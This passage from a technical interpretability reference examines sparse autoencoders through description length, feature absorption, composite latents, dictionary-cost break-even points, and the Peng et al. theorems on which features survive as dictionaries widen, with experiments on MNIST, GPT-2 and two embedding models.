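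The conditional code has a higher L0 than the code with "other animal", but it is the shortest possible code because its average length equals the joint entropy. The paper's formula for the conditional code's L0 is wrong. It adds the share of tokens with an animal to the share of animals that are birds, which gives 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. The "bird" latent is active on 5% of all tokens, so L0 is p_A + p_B = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. This is still higher than the L0 of the code with "other animal", and the error doesn't affect the comparison in bits.

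The conditional code is only 1.6% shorter than the code with "other animal". Most of the improvement over the first row comes from making the latents mutually exclusive, which also shortens a per-latent code. Under a per-latent code, absorption shortens the description of any nested pair whose broader feature is present on at most half of the tokens, because H(p_A − p_B) is then smaller than H(p_A). Counting bits removes this incentive for absorption only if the code takes the hierarchy into account.

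An ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot express such knowledge. According to the blog version, the encoder and decoder would both need the same explicit hierarchy, because otherwise the dependencies would be hard to identify when calculating the description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, where a latent can be active only if its parent is. They argue that this preserves independent additivity, since a person can understand each tree separately.

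### Selecting an autoencoder

Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose among autoencoders after training. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the error, either in the reconstruction or in the language model's predictions when it runs on the reconstructed activations.
2. Train autoencoders with different widths and values of L0 that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latent activations more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance, to find how much precision they need.
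4. Calculate the entropy of each latent from a histogram of its rounded activations, and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the autoencoder with the smallest total.

All latents get the same precision, but the number of bits each one takes depends on the histogram of its values. A latent with only two values takes at most one bit per token, while one whose strength varies widely takes more.

The procedure can only choose among autoencoders already trained with an ordinary sparsity objective. If they all contain a latent for "blue square", the chosen one will too. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this reliance on trained models a limitation and suggest adding entropy to the training loss.

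The choice of tolerance may also affect which autoencoder has the shorter description. A reader of the blog version of *Interpretability as Compression* asked whether one autoencoder could win at low accuracy and another at high accuracy. One of the researchers replied that they expected this if all latents used the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously. Fel and colleagues base their tolerance on what the activations are used for. They made DINOv3's activations progressively coarser and measured how well simple classifiers still worked. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until the coarser activations explained less than about 80% of the variance, but depth estimation required about 90%.

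Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders, usually for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and compared those that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each nonzero activation to roughly 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001.

At this fixed error, narrow autoencoders with a high L0 had long descriptions because they transmitted many activations. Their latents were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns covering much of the image. Wide autoencoders with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because identifying the active latents took more bits. Their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, with latents that resembled pen strokes and could contribute to several different digits.

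This is evidence that description length can favour reusable parts over memorised wholes, on data not constructed for the purpose. It is weaker evidence about features and composites, because a stroke is both a composite of the fragments in the narrow dictionary and a part of the digits in the wide one, and there is no independent standard for deciding whether the fragment, the stroke or the digit is the true feature. The researchers also judged the latents by eye, at a single tolerance. They noticed that descriptions started to lengthen at about the width where more latents went unused, but did not check this systematically.

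*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) claims that switching from sparsity to description length solves three problems: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of width and the lack of a unique explanation. The claim about feature splitting is too strong. Description length discourages composites of two independent features, but the coloured shapes and nested features show that a per-latent code can still favour splitting.

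The claim about uniqueness comes from *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a follow-up post from October 2024. Suppose a dictionary has directions d₁ and d₂ and a third direction equal to d₂ − αd₁, ignoring the rescaling to length one. The activation d₁ + d₂ then has two exact descriptions. One uses d₁ and d₂ at strength 1, and the other uses d₁ at strength 1 + α and the third direction at strength 1. Both have an L0 of 2, so L0 doesn't distinguish them. The description whose strengths are more common for its latents takes fewer bits. Comparing lengths breaks many ties but doesn't guarantee a unique answer. For example, the factored and three-latent codes have the same length at the switch points calculated above.

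### The GPT-2 example

To show that very wide dictionaries are inefficient, Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler estimate that doesn't require the frequency of each latent. The description length is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for the strength of an active latent and D is the width of the dictionary. The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which latent is active. They compare three ways of describing the activations of GPT-2 Small, with B = 7:

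| Description | L0 | Width D | Printed bits per token | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public autoencoder for layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| The 768 activations themselves | 768 | not needed | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent per possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The third description has a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Identifying one of them takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits, and the strength takes another 7 bits, for a total of 2,006. The printed figure is 7 × 1,999, but the formula adds these quantities. When a reader of the blog version queried the figure, one of the researchers confirmed the multiplication and replied that the smaller figure still exceeds 1,405.

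That is true, but the correction weakens the example considerably. Memorising every text now takes only 1.4 times as many bits as the autoencoder, down from 10 times. It also takes less than half as many bits as sending the activations directly. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance, whereas the other two descriptions are exact. Describing the missing 7% may take more than the 601 bits that the autoencoder saves over memorising.

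Both figures are also loose upper bounds. The formula includes bits for the order of the 65 active latents, which the receiver doesn't need. Leaving out the order reduces the autoencoder's total by log₂(65!) = 302 bits, to about 1,103. The 1,999 bits come from treating all sequences as equally likely. If a good language model can compress ordinary text to 5 bits per token, identifying 128 tokens takes only 640 bits.

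This formula also treats composites differently from the sum of entropies. By a calculation made for this reference, adding one latent to a dictionary of 25,000 increases the bound by 65 × log₂(25,001 / 25,000), or 0.0038 bits per token. If strengths are fixed (B is zero), a composite saves log₂ 25,000 = 14.6 bits on each token where both features occur. It therefore shortens the message if the pair occurs on more than about 1 token in 3,900, whether or not the features are correlated. Two independent features that are each present on 2% of tokens occur together on 1 token in 2,500, so adding a composite for them lowers the bound but not the sum of entropies. The bound behaves much like an L0 penalty with a small added penalty on dictionary width.

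The bound fails entirely for an even simpler form of memorisation, a dictionary with one entry for each activation in the dataset. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe their extreme dictionary this way, but their value of D counts every possible text. A dataset of 300 million tokens would need only 300 million entries. Identifying an entry takes 28 bits and recording its strength takes 7, for a total of 35 bits per token, one fortieth of the autoencoder's 1,405. Only the bits for the dictionary itself count against this solution.

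## Charging for the dictionary itself

Including the dictionary in the description length rules out memorising every activation, and it rules out composites for rare combinations because they would add more bits than they save. Otherwise it is a weak deterrent, because the sender transmits the dictionary only once and a small saving on every token eventually outweighs the bits added by extra latents. It has no effect on absorption, which needs no extra latents. For the coloured shapes, the number of tokens needed for the composites to break even ranges from about 2,000 to infinity, depending on how the message encodes the latents.

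### The whole message

To rebuild N activations to a given accuracy, a receiver needs the dictionary. For each token, the receiver also needs a list of the active latents, their activations, and a correction for the residual, the part of the vector that the latents miss. The total length is

bits = L(dictionary) + N × [L(which latents) + L(activations) + L(residual)]

where the lengths in brackets are averages per token. A dictionary of n latents in d dimensions, with w bits per weight, takes n × d × w bits. Its share per token is that number divided by N.

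Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length, which makes little difference at a fixed width. The GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 latents in 768 dimensions takes 154 million bits at 8 bits per weight. Over 300 million tokens, that is about half a bit per token, compared with up to 1,405 bits per token for the latents and their activations.

Memorisation is different because the dictionary's width grows with the data. If every activation has its own entry, each token adds 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits to the dictionary, however many tokens there are. Adding the 35 bits for the index and strength gives 6,179 bits per token, more than four times the autoencoder's 1,405.

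The residual term makes autoencoders with different errors comparable. For a Gaussian error, reducing the variance by a factor r takes ½ log₂ r bits in each dimension. If the 7% of variance that the GPT-2 autoencoder misses is spread evenly over 768 dimensions, reducing it to 1% takes another 1,078 bits per token. By the same formula, a 0.2% larger error variance adds about one bit per token, which is as much as composites save on the coloured shapes. The comparisons below assume exact reconstruction. If a composite fits slightly worse because strengths vary, it could easily lose its advantage.

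### How many tokens pay for a composite

Extra latents pay for themselves once the bits they save equal the bits they add to the dictionary. The break-even number of tokens is therefore

N = (extra latents × d × w) / (bits saved per token)

These values were calculated for this reference with d = 768 and w = 8. The calculation assumes that the message encodes each latent separately, every input contains one object, all combinations are equally common and strengths are fixed. The offset b is the activation with no object present.

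For three colours and three shapes, the three extra latents take 18,432 bits and save 0.98 bits per token, so they give a net saving after about 19,000 tokens, or fewer than 150 texts of 128 tokens.

Five attributes with twenty values each need 100 factored latents or 20⁵ = 3.2 million composites. The factored code takes 28.6 bits per token and the composite code takes 23.1, which saves about 5.6 bits per token. The larger dictionary adds 19.7 billion bits, so the composite code gives a shorter total description only after about 3.5 billion tokens. Bricken and colleagues exceeded that number when they trained their dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors.

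Beyond five attributes, the dictionary soon takes too many bits to describe for composites to be worthwhile. Each further attribute saves at most another 1.44 bits per token, while the number of composites grows twentyfold. A sixth attribute raises the break-even point to 56 billion tokens, and a seventh to nearly a trillion.

A dictionary doesn't need a latent for every combination, however, so it is more realistic to consider one pair at a time. Suppose A and B are rare features that occur together r times as often as they would by chance, but still on only a small share of the tokens with either one. A composite then saves about log₂ r − 1.44 bits on each joint token, and it has to save 6,144 bits in total:

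| Co-occurrence relative to chance, r | Bits saved per joint token | Joint tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 43,000 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 7,000 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 5.20 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 720 |

Above the earlier threshold, where a pair co-occurs about 2.7 times as often as chance, counting the dictionary's description length rules out a latent for the pair only if the pair has too few joint tokens. In a dataset of 8 billion tokens, a pair that co-occurs at 100 times the chance rate justifies its own latent if it occurs at least once in about 7 million tokens.

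Absorption doesn't change the dictionary's length, so charging for the dictionary doesn't affect nested features. If two features always occur together, the charge even favours the composite, because one latent replaces two.

The result also depends on which tokens count towards N. The training set is the obvious choice, but a researcher who wants to explain 1,000 particular tokens could set N to 1,000. Even the composites for the coloured shapes would then add more bits to the dictionary than they save in the codes.

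### An earlier method that chose its own width

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, built a complete learning method for small image patches on a message of this kind. They first send the number of active entries and then which ones are active, using log₂ p + log₂ C(p, k) bits for k active entries out of p. In the example they plot, this takes more bits than sending the coefficients' sizes.

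With n samples, they round the weights to steps of 1/√n, the best step size for estimated parameters in a two-part code. Each weight then takes about ½ log₂ n bits, apart from a term that depends on how predictable the weight is. The bits per weight grow with more data, but so slowly that the dictionary's share per token still falls towards zero. Using ½ log₂ n instead of 8 bits lowers the break-even point for the coloured shapes from 19,000 tokens to about 16,000. For the five attributes, the break-even point rises from 3.5 billion tokens to about 7.2 billion, where each weight takes 16 bits.

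The receiver must also know how often each latent is active, which the break-even formula leaves out. Ramírez and Sapiro avoid sending these frequencies by letting the receiver estimate them from the samples already decoded. The early estimates are inaccurate and add roughly ½ log₂ N bits per latent, which is negligible compared with 6,144 bits.

Their method can build a dictionary in either direction. The forward version starts with no entries and adds one at a time, re-optimising the dictionary after each addition, until the total length stops falling. The backward version starts with a large dictionary and removes the least-used entries. On one standard test image, the results were:

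| Method | Entries | Bits per pixel | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 |
| Forward | 34 | 5.19 | 800 |
| Forward, with fewer optimisation steps | 20 | 5.22 | 150 |

All three are well below the raw image's 8 bits per pixel. The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many entries as the smallest, but its description is less than 2% shorter. Description length gave a definite answer for each search, but it differed little between very different widths. If language-model activations behave similarly, the total length will be a poor guide to whether a particular composite belongs in the dictionary.

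### Charging each latent for its largest activation

Counting the entries in use gives no gradient for training, for the same reason that L0 doesn't. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, use a substitute. Their loss, summed over the whole dataset, is

squared error + λ₁ × (sum of all activations) + λ₂ × (sum over latents of each latent's largest activation)

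The last term is called a row-wise maximum penalty because each row of the activation matrix holds one latent's activations on every token. A latent incurs this penalty once, whether it is active on one token or a million.

A follow-up by Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, derives when the penalty removes a latent that the others can do without. Switching the latent off lowers the loss if

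λ₁ + λ₂ × (largest activation / sum of activations) > 2η

where η is a limit on how strongly the latent's direction correlates with the error that the other latents leave. For a latent that always has the same strength, the ratio in brackets is 1 divided by the number of tokens on which it is active. The charge per use therefore falls as the latent is used more, just as it does when the charge is in bits.

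The 2025 paper interprets the penalty as the length of the model's description, but the correspondence is loose, because halving a latent's largest activation halves its penalty without changing the number of bits needed to describe its direction. The derivation from a probabilistic model also leads to a hard upper limit on each latent's activation, and the 2026 paper describes the penalty on the largest activation as a convex substitute for that limit.

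The size of λ₂ also matters. For two perpendicular features of equal, fixed strength, a composite adds √2 × λ₂ to the penalty once and saves 0.59 × λ₁ on each joint token, with both amounts multiplied by the strength and shrinkage ignored. By this reference's own calculation, the composite lowers the total penalty after 2.4 × λ₂/λ₁ joint tokens. The two papers recommend λ₂ = 1 and estimate λ₁ at 1.31 for their data. With those weights, two or three joint tokens would be enough. λ₂ would have to be more than a thousand times λ₁ for the threshold to reach a few thousand joint tokens, as it does when the dictionary is measured in bits.

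The experiments measured reconstruction error and how many of the dictionary's 128 possible entries were used, on 8 × 8 greyscale patches from two collections of small photographs. On the first collection, CIFAR-100, the root-mean-square error on test patches was 0.099 with both penalties and 0.112 without the maximum penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder's error was 0.104, which is within the variation between runs. In a smaller comparison with 2,000 training patches, the new method used 19 entries and the JumpReLU autoencoder used 61.

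An extra penalty should normally raise the error, at least on the training data. The improvement could come from better generalisation or from the optimiser finding a better solution, and the experiments don't separate the two. Zhao and colleagues also used the method to compress the image representations in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. With eightfold compression, accuracy on one standard test fell from 78.5% to 76.9%, and training a small adapter raised it to 78.2%.

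The results show that a penalty on entries in use can produce a compact dictionary with a low error, but they don't test whether the remaining entries are features or composites, or what a compact dictionary would contain if the data had known features that often occurred together. The dictionary is also much narrower than the data, with 19 entries for 64 pixels, whereas sparse autoencoders for language models usually have many more entries than input dimensions.

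### When latents share a label

Fel and colleagues count all four parts of the message for their blocks of directions. For G blocks of b directions each, the dictionary's share per token is

½ × G × b(d − b) × log₂ N / N

The factor ½ log₂ N is the number of bits per weight that Ramírez and Sapiro use. The count is b(d − b) instead of bd because the receiver needs only the subspace that a block spans, not particular axes within it. The active values and the residual each take ½ log₂(variance/δ) bits in every direction where the variance exceeds the permitted error δ.

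Blocks save bits because their directions share labels, and the dictionary contributes little to the saving. With 100 million tokens and 768 dimensions, the dictionary adds 3.3 bits per token whether it contains 8,192 blocks of four directions or 32,768 separate directions.

The finding that blocks of two to four directions give the shortest description comes from the variant whose directions are perpendicular within each block. A second variant, with unrestricted directions, did best with blocks of one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. In all variants, description length changed little near the best block size, and Fel and colleagues regard the advantage of moderate blocks as more reliable than any exact size.

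Grouping gives a third way to describe A and B. Suppose the dictionary has 25,000 entries, so a label takes 14.6 bits, and each strength takes 7 bits. The following lengths were calculated for this reference:

| Code | Bits when only A is present | Bits when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 21.6 | 43.2 |
| Three-latent code, A and B in a fixed ratio | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| One block for A and B | 28.6 | 28.6 |

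The composite gives the shortest code if the ratio of A to B never changes. If the ratio varies, the composite alone can no longer represent both features exactly, but the block still can. The block also takes fewer bits than separate latents if more than 32% of the tokens with either feature have both. Grouping therefore removes much of the reason to use composites when features usually occur together in varying proportions. Grouping is a poor choice when features usually occur apart, because the sender transmits both strengths even when one is zero.

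There is some evidence that blocks keep such structures whole. Fel and colleagues summed points from known low-dimensional shapes, such as circles and spheres, and tested how well one dictionary entry could recover each shape's contribution. Blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in that contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder, which split each shape into many directions. However, the data followed the structure that blocks assume. In InceptionV1, an older image model, one block responded to curves at every orientation, while each individual latent covered a narrow range.

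But a block doesn't determine which directions inside it are features. Rotating its axes leaves the reconstruction, the sparsity penalty and the description length unchanged. If A and B share a block, the axes could lie along A and B, along A + B and A − B, or anywhere between. Fel and colleagues choose the axes afterwards by finding the directions of greatest variation. For two features that usually occur together, the first axis would lie close to A + B, so the composite direction would reappear when the block is interpreted.

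### Other codes give other answers

The break-even points above all depend on the code for the active latents. By a calculation made for this reference, with the same dictionary charge throughout, composites pay for themselves after the following numbers of tokens:

| Code for the active latents | Three colours and three shapes | Five attributes of twenty values |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent separately | 19,000 | 3.5 billion |
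| One number for the whole set of active latents | 25,000 | 4.3 billion |
| An index and a 7-bit strength for each active latent | 2,000 | 0.5 billion |
| One choice per attribute | never | never |

The second code is the combinatorial one, log₂ C(p, k), with k known in advance. The third assumes that all of an object's features share one strength, which the factored code repeats for each feature. The last code already reaches the minimum length with factored latents, so composites cannot shorten it and their larger dictionary only adds to the total length. Moving the offset b to a red circle also prevents composites from ever saving enough bits to make up for their larger dictionary in the three-by-three case.

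The code for the dictionary matters just as much. The direction for "blue square" is the sum of two others, so a sender who has already transmitted the six features can define each composite by naming its colour and shape. That takes 3.2 bits instead of 6,144. All nine composites then add only 29 bits to the factored dictionary, and they save that many bits after about 30 tokens. For the five attributes, the break-even point falls from 3.5 billion tokens to about 12 million. Counting the dictionary's bits properly can thus make the total description shorter with composites, although the message would still contain the separate features, with the composites as abbreviations.

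The choice of code also complicates the earlier argument about incoherent autoencoders, in which description length breaks L0's ties by giving a shorter length to the description with more common strengths. Which strengths are common depends on which description the encoder usually produces. If an encoder always produced the other description, that description's strengths would become common, and a code fitted to them could then make it the shorter one. One encoder's complete messages may still be shorter than the other's, but only for a given code and precision.

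*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, makes part of this dependence explicit. It divides the length of an explanation into two parts. The first describes a model's components and the connections between them, and the second relates those components to concepts a person already has. Compressing the model improves the explanation only if the first part shrinks by at least as much as the second grows.

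Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always meets this condition if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. The result depends mostly on that assumption. Applying the theorem to "blue square" would first require knowing whether people find nine combinations or six parts easier to understand, which is close to the original question. They accept that the interpretation cost depends on the person.

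Their worked example is a small classifier of animals and colours, described using 8 bits per parameter and 16 bits per component or connection. Describing it as one block of weights takes 2,096 bits. A version with partly shared parts takes 1,824, and separating the colour part from the animal part reduces this to 1,744. They consider the constants less important than the direction of the change. This is right for the last step, which shortens the description whatever the constants are because it removes both parameters and connections. But the first step removes 48 parameters and adds seven components or connections, so at 2 bits per parameter it would lengthen the description. Composites involve a similar trade-off, since they add latents to the dictionary but reduce the number active on each token, so the constants can determine whether they shorten the description.

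The framework also differs from the two-part code because it describes the model, a fixed function, rather than a growing collection of activations. There is therefore no N over which to spread the description length of the components. The paper does not discuss the coloured shapes, but in that example the framework's representation cost would be higher for nine separately described directions than for six, however many tokens the model processed.

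## When separate features are predicted to survive

Common features can keep their own latents as a dictionary widens if training fixes the number of active latents at a suitable value instead of penalising each one. Peng and colleagues prove this for features whose strengths vary freely, and their experiments partly support it. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Whether broad features survived seemed to depend more on how many latents could be active than on dictionary width.

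### Which dictionaries the theory allows

The theory assumes the additive picture used throughout this reference, with at most K of the model's M features present on any input. It also assumes that the features' strengths can be recovered from the activation, which doesn't follow from the additive picture alone. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats storing features linearly and reading them back linearly as separate claims. The theory here requires only that some function, linear or not, can recover the strengths.

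Peng and colleagues describe a dictionary by its size, or width, m and its "description length" k. Here k is the largest number of latents active on any one input, not a number of bits. It corresponds to the budget of a TopK autoencoder, so "budget" is a clearer name for it.

The dictionary must also satisfy a restricted isometry condition. If B is the matrix of decoder directions, then

‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

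for every list of strengths v with at most 2k nonzero entries, positive or negative, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This means that no small group of latents can come close to cancelling out. The number 2k appears because two codes with k active latents each differ in at most 2k places. If both codes gave the same activation, their difference would reconstruct to zero, and the condition allows that only if the codes are identical. Every activation therefore has at most one exact code within the budget.

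The three-latent code fails this condition whenever the budget is two or more. If A and B have perpendicular directions u and v and the composite points along (u + v)/√2, then strengths of 1, 1 and −√2 cancel exactly, which no positive γ permits. A dictionary may contain the composite with either A or B, but not all three. The theory therefore excludes the three-latent code by definition, without comparing its sparsity penalty or description length with the factored code's.

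### The uniqueness theorem

The uniqueness theorem also requires the features to be rich. This means that inputs exist for every combination of K features, and that their strengths don't fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. For two features, the pairs of strengths (a, b) must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. Under these conditions, any dictionary that reconstructs every possible input exactly has the following limits:

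- Its budget cannot be smaller than K.
- If it has fewer than M latents, its budget must be at least 2K.
- If it has exactly M latents and a budget of K, its latents are the features themselves.

Composites cannot lower the budget because the strengths of A and B vary freely. Each composite fits only one ratio of A to B, so no finite set of them can fit strengths that fill an area. The same reasoning applies to K features at once, because finitely many sets of fewer than K latents cannot fill a K-dimensional region.

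The lower limit on dictionary size follows from a counting argument. Suppose the budget is below 2K and each feature is linked to the latents that reproduce its direction. Any group of up to 2K features spans as many dimensions as it has members, so it must link to at least that many latents. Any group of up to K features links to fewer than 2K latents, because a single set of active latents has to reproduce the whole group. Peng and colleagues prove from these two facts that every feature can be paired with a different latent, so the dictionary has at least M latents.

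They illustrate the theorem with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves one vocabulary entry and one word in each description. But to describe a tree on its own, the person now needs a second word, "nosidewalk", and has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is back to two words, and a lone tree takes two words to describe instead of one. As directions, the two words are sidewalk + tree and −sidewalk. Describing a lone sidewalk would require a third direction, −tree, but the three directions would then add up to zero, which violates the isometry condition.

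A further theorem shows that if the features point in random directions in d dimensions, a dictionary of M′ latents needs a budget of at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M, however few features each input has. In 3,072 dimensions, leaving out 1% of the latents raises the required budget to at least 32, and leaving out 10% raises it to at least 309.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with more latents than features, which would have room for composites. A similar argument, worked out for this reference, covers them if the budget is still K and M is at least 2K − 1. Each set of K features must span the same space as some set of K latents, and if two of these feature sets share only one feature, that feature must have its own latent. Because each activation has only one code, any additional latents never activate. The argument fails with a budget of K + 1, because a dictionary could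 then replace one feature with two latents that are always active together and add up to it.

If colour and shape have fixed strengths, none of this predicts that their features will stay separate, because nine composites can then reproduce every coloured shape with a budget of one. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the strengths of the model's features vary freely relative to one another, which nobody has established.

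### From exact dictionaries to trained ones

Trained dictionaries usually have fewer latents than the model has features, and their reconstructions contain errors. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. It applies to dictionaries that stay within the budget K, satisfy the isometry condition, and have a squared error within a constant factor of the minimum. The objective contains no sparsity penalty.

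In the training inputs, whenever one feature is present, any other given feature must be absent with at least some fixed probability. Feature strengths must also spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, without gaps or concentrations. As a simplification, every input has exactly K features.

Let p₁, p₂, … be the fractions of inputs on which the features are present, in decreasing order. The tail mass is the sum over the features that don't fit in the dictionary,

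T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

This is the average number of features on an input that are not among the m most common. The recovery principle states that the dictionary recovers every feature i for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C depends on the accuracy demanded but not on m or M. Recovering a feature means that some latent points in nearly the same direction and, with a suitable threshold, is active on nearly the same inputs.

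The proof starts with a dictionary containing the m most common features, which has an error of at most K × T(m). A well-trained dictionary must therefore also have a small error when the tail mass is small, so it must reconstruct common combinations of features well. For a budget of two, if A and B together match one pair of latents, and A and C together match another, the latent that both pairs share must match A. This step requires A to sometimes occur without B, because no amount of data could separate the two if they always occurred together.

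The guarantee is weak in practice. If pᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only as √m, so it covers a shrinking share of the dictionary. By a calculation made for this reference, the published proof also gives a constant C above 10³⁰⁰⁰ for a budget of 32, so the tail mass would have to be below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ for the theorem to apply. The theorem supports the idea that common features tend to survive, but it gives no usable estimate of how many do.

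Simulations gave much better results than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues generated activations in 512 dimensions from 4,096 features, with eight features on each input. In their baseline setting, the autoencoders had a budget of eight, and at every width 94% to 96% of latents had a counterpart with similar activations in all the larger dictionaries. Much smaller budgets reduced this agreement sharply.

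### A parent and its children

Nested features violate the recovery principle's conditions because the child never occurs without its parent, as with "labrador" and "dog". A hierarchical version of the principle covers families of one parent and two children, where an active family always has its parent and exactly one child present. The tail mass counts the families that don't fit in the dictionary when each takes three latents. If the parent is common enough relative to this tail, the dictionary has one latent that is active when the parent is present and one for each child.

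This version guarantees when the latents are active but not where they point, because several sets of directions work equally well. If the parent has strength a and direction u, and a child has strength b and direction v, then

au + bv = (a + tb)u + b(v − tu)

for any t. When t is zero or positive, the same two latents are active on the same inputs, so the child's direction may have some of the parent's direction subtracted from it.

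Absorption corresponds to a negative t, which makes the parent's activation a + tb negative whenever the parent is weak and the child is strong. Peng and colleagues assume that such inputs occur, so even partial absorption cannot be exact. If parents were always about as strong as their children, partial absorption could be exact, as in the earlier example with strengths between 1 and 2.

They use a "pet" feature with children "cat" and "dog" to show what happens as the family gets more latents:

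1. A single latent points along 2 × pet + cat + dog and is active for every pet.
2. With two latents, one points along pet + cat and the other along pet + dog. Neither is active for all pets, so the general feature seems to have disappeared.
3. With three latents, each feature can have its own, and a latent for all pets returns.

They call the temporary loss of the parent "mesoscale feature splitting" because it happens only at intermediate widths. However, the strengths in their worked example are fixed, so the two composites are already exact. A third latent lowers the error only if the strengths vary and the budget allows two latents to be active for the family.

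The following values show how much the budget matters. They were calculated for this reference, assuming perpendicular directions, equally common cats and dogs, and strengths for the parent and child that vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Latents for the family | Active at once | Squared length left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed latent | 1 | 33% |
| Two composites | 1 | 12.5% |
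| Three separate latents | 1 | 25% |
| Three separate latents | 2 | 0% |

If only one latent can be active for the family, the composites have half the error of the separate latents, even though there is one fewer of them. In that case, allowing more latents to be active would bring the parent latent back, but widening the dictionary would not.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions), embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model, they trained TopK autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million texts. The budget rose with the width, from 32 for the four narrowest dictionaries to 128 for the two widest.

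A direction counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. The last column of the table gives the share of Gemini directions that had a match in a dictionary of the same width trained from a different random seed.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
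| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

At a width of 32,768, changing the seed alone lost almost as many matches as widening the dictionary did. This agrees with the finding in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) that there is less agreement between seeds in larger autoencoders. Much of the variation that looks like feature splitting may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

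The matching threshold of 0.7 is too low to separate features from composites. A composite of two perpendicular, equally strong features has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them, just above the threshold. A latent for "pet" could therefore count as persistent because a wider dictionary had a latent for "pet + cat".

Matching by activations is a better test. For rare features of fixed strength, a composite's activation has a correlation of 0.7 with one of its parts only if the composite is present on about half of that part's inputs. By this measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents at a width of 4,096 were persistent, so most of the persistence is not an artefact of the threshold. A composite could still persist, for example if its two features nearly always occur together in the same ratio.

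More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In Gemini dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the narrowest dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across random seeds. The latents that reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction, while most of the others were rare and responded to superficial features of the text. Those unstable latents still lay in subspaces that reappeared. Composites could explain this, since A and B span the same plane as A and A + B, but the finding doesn't show that they caused the variation.

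Peng and colleagues also compared the autoencoders with k-means clustering, which assigns each text to exactly one cluster. As the number of clusters grew, all the clusters became smaller. Wider autoencoders had about as many common latents as narrower autoencoders, plus rarer latents. Part of this difference comes from the larger budgets, but a control comparison with the budget fixed at 128 is also available.

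Training on different data gave further evidence for shared features. Between pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 latents, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the data, the highest figure was 15% and the median was 1%. Excluding every direction with more than one possible partner lowered the autoencoders' range only slightly, to 25–57%. This exclusion would discard a match in which "blue" and "square" both resembled "blue square", so such confusion probably explains few of the matches.

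An earlier version of the paper, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicted that different embedding models share features. In the widest dictionaries, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents had activations that matched between Gemini and Nemotron at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 matched at 0.5.

### The disappearing prefix

Peng and colleagues tested whether wide dictionaries contain both parents and children, using three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they selected the single latent that detected it best and measured its accuracy on separate examples. Average accuracy was highest at a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies.

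The clearest example of a parent disappearing and returning was the latent for words starting with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. The table shows the share of words with each longer prefix that activated the latent closest to the general "a" direction.

| Width | Budget | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
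| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

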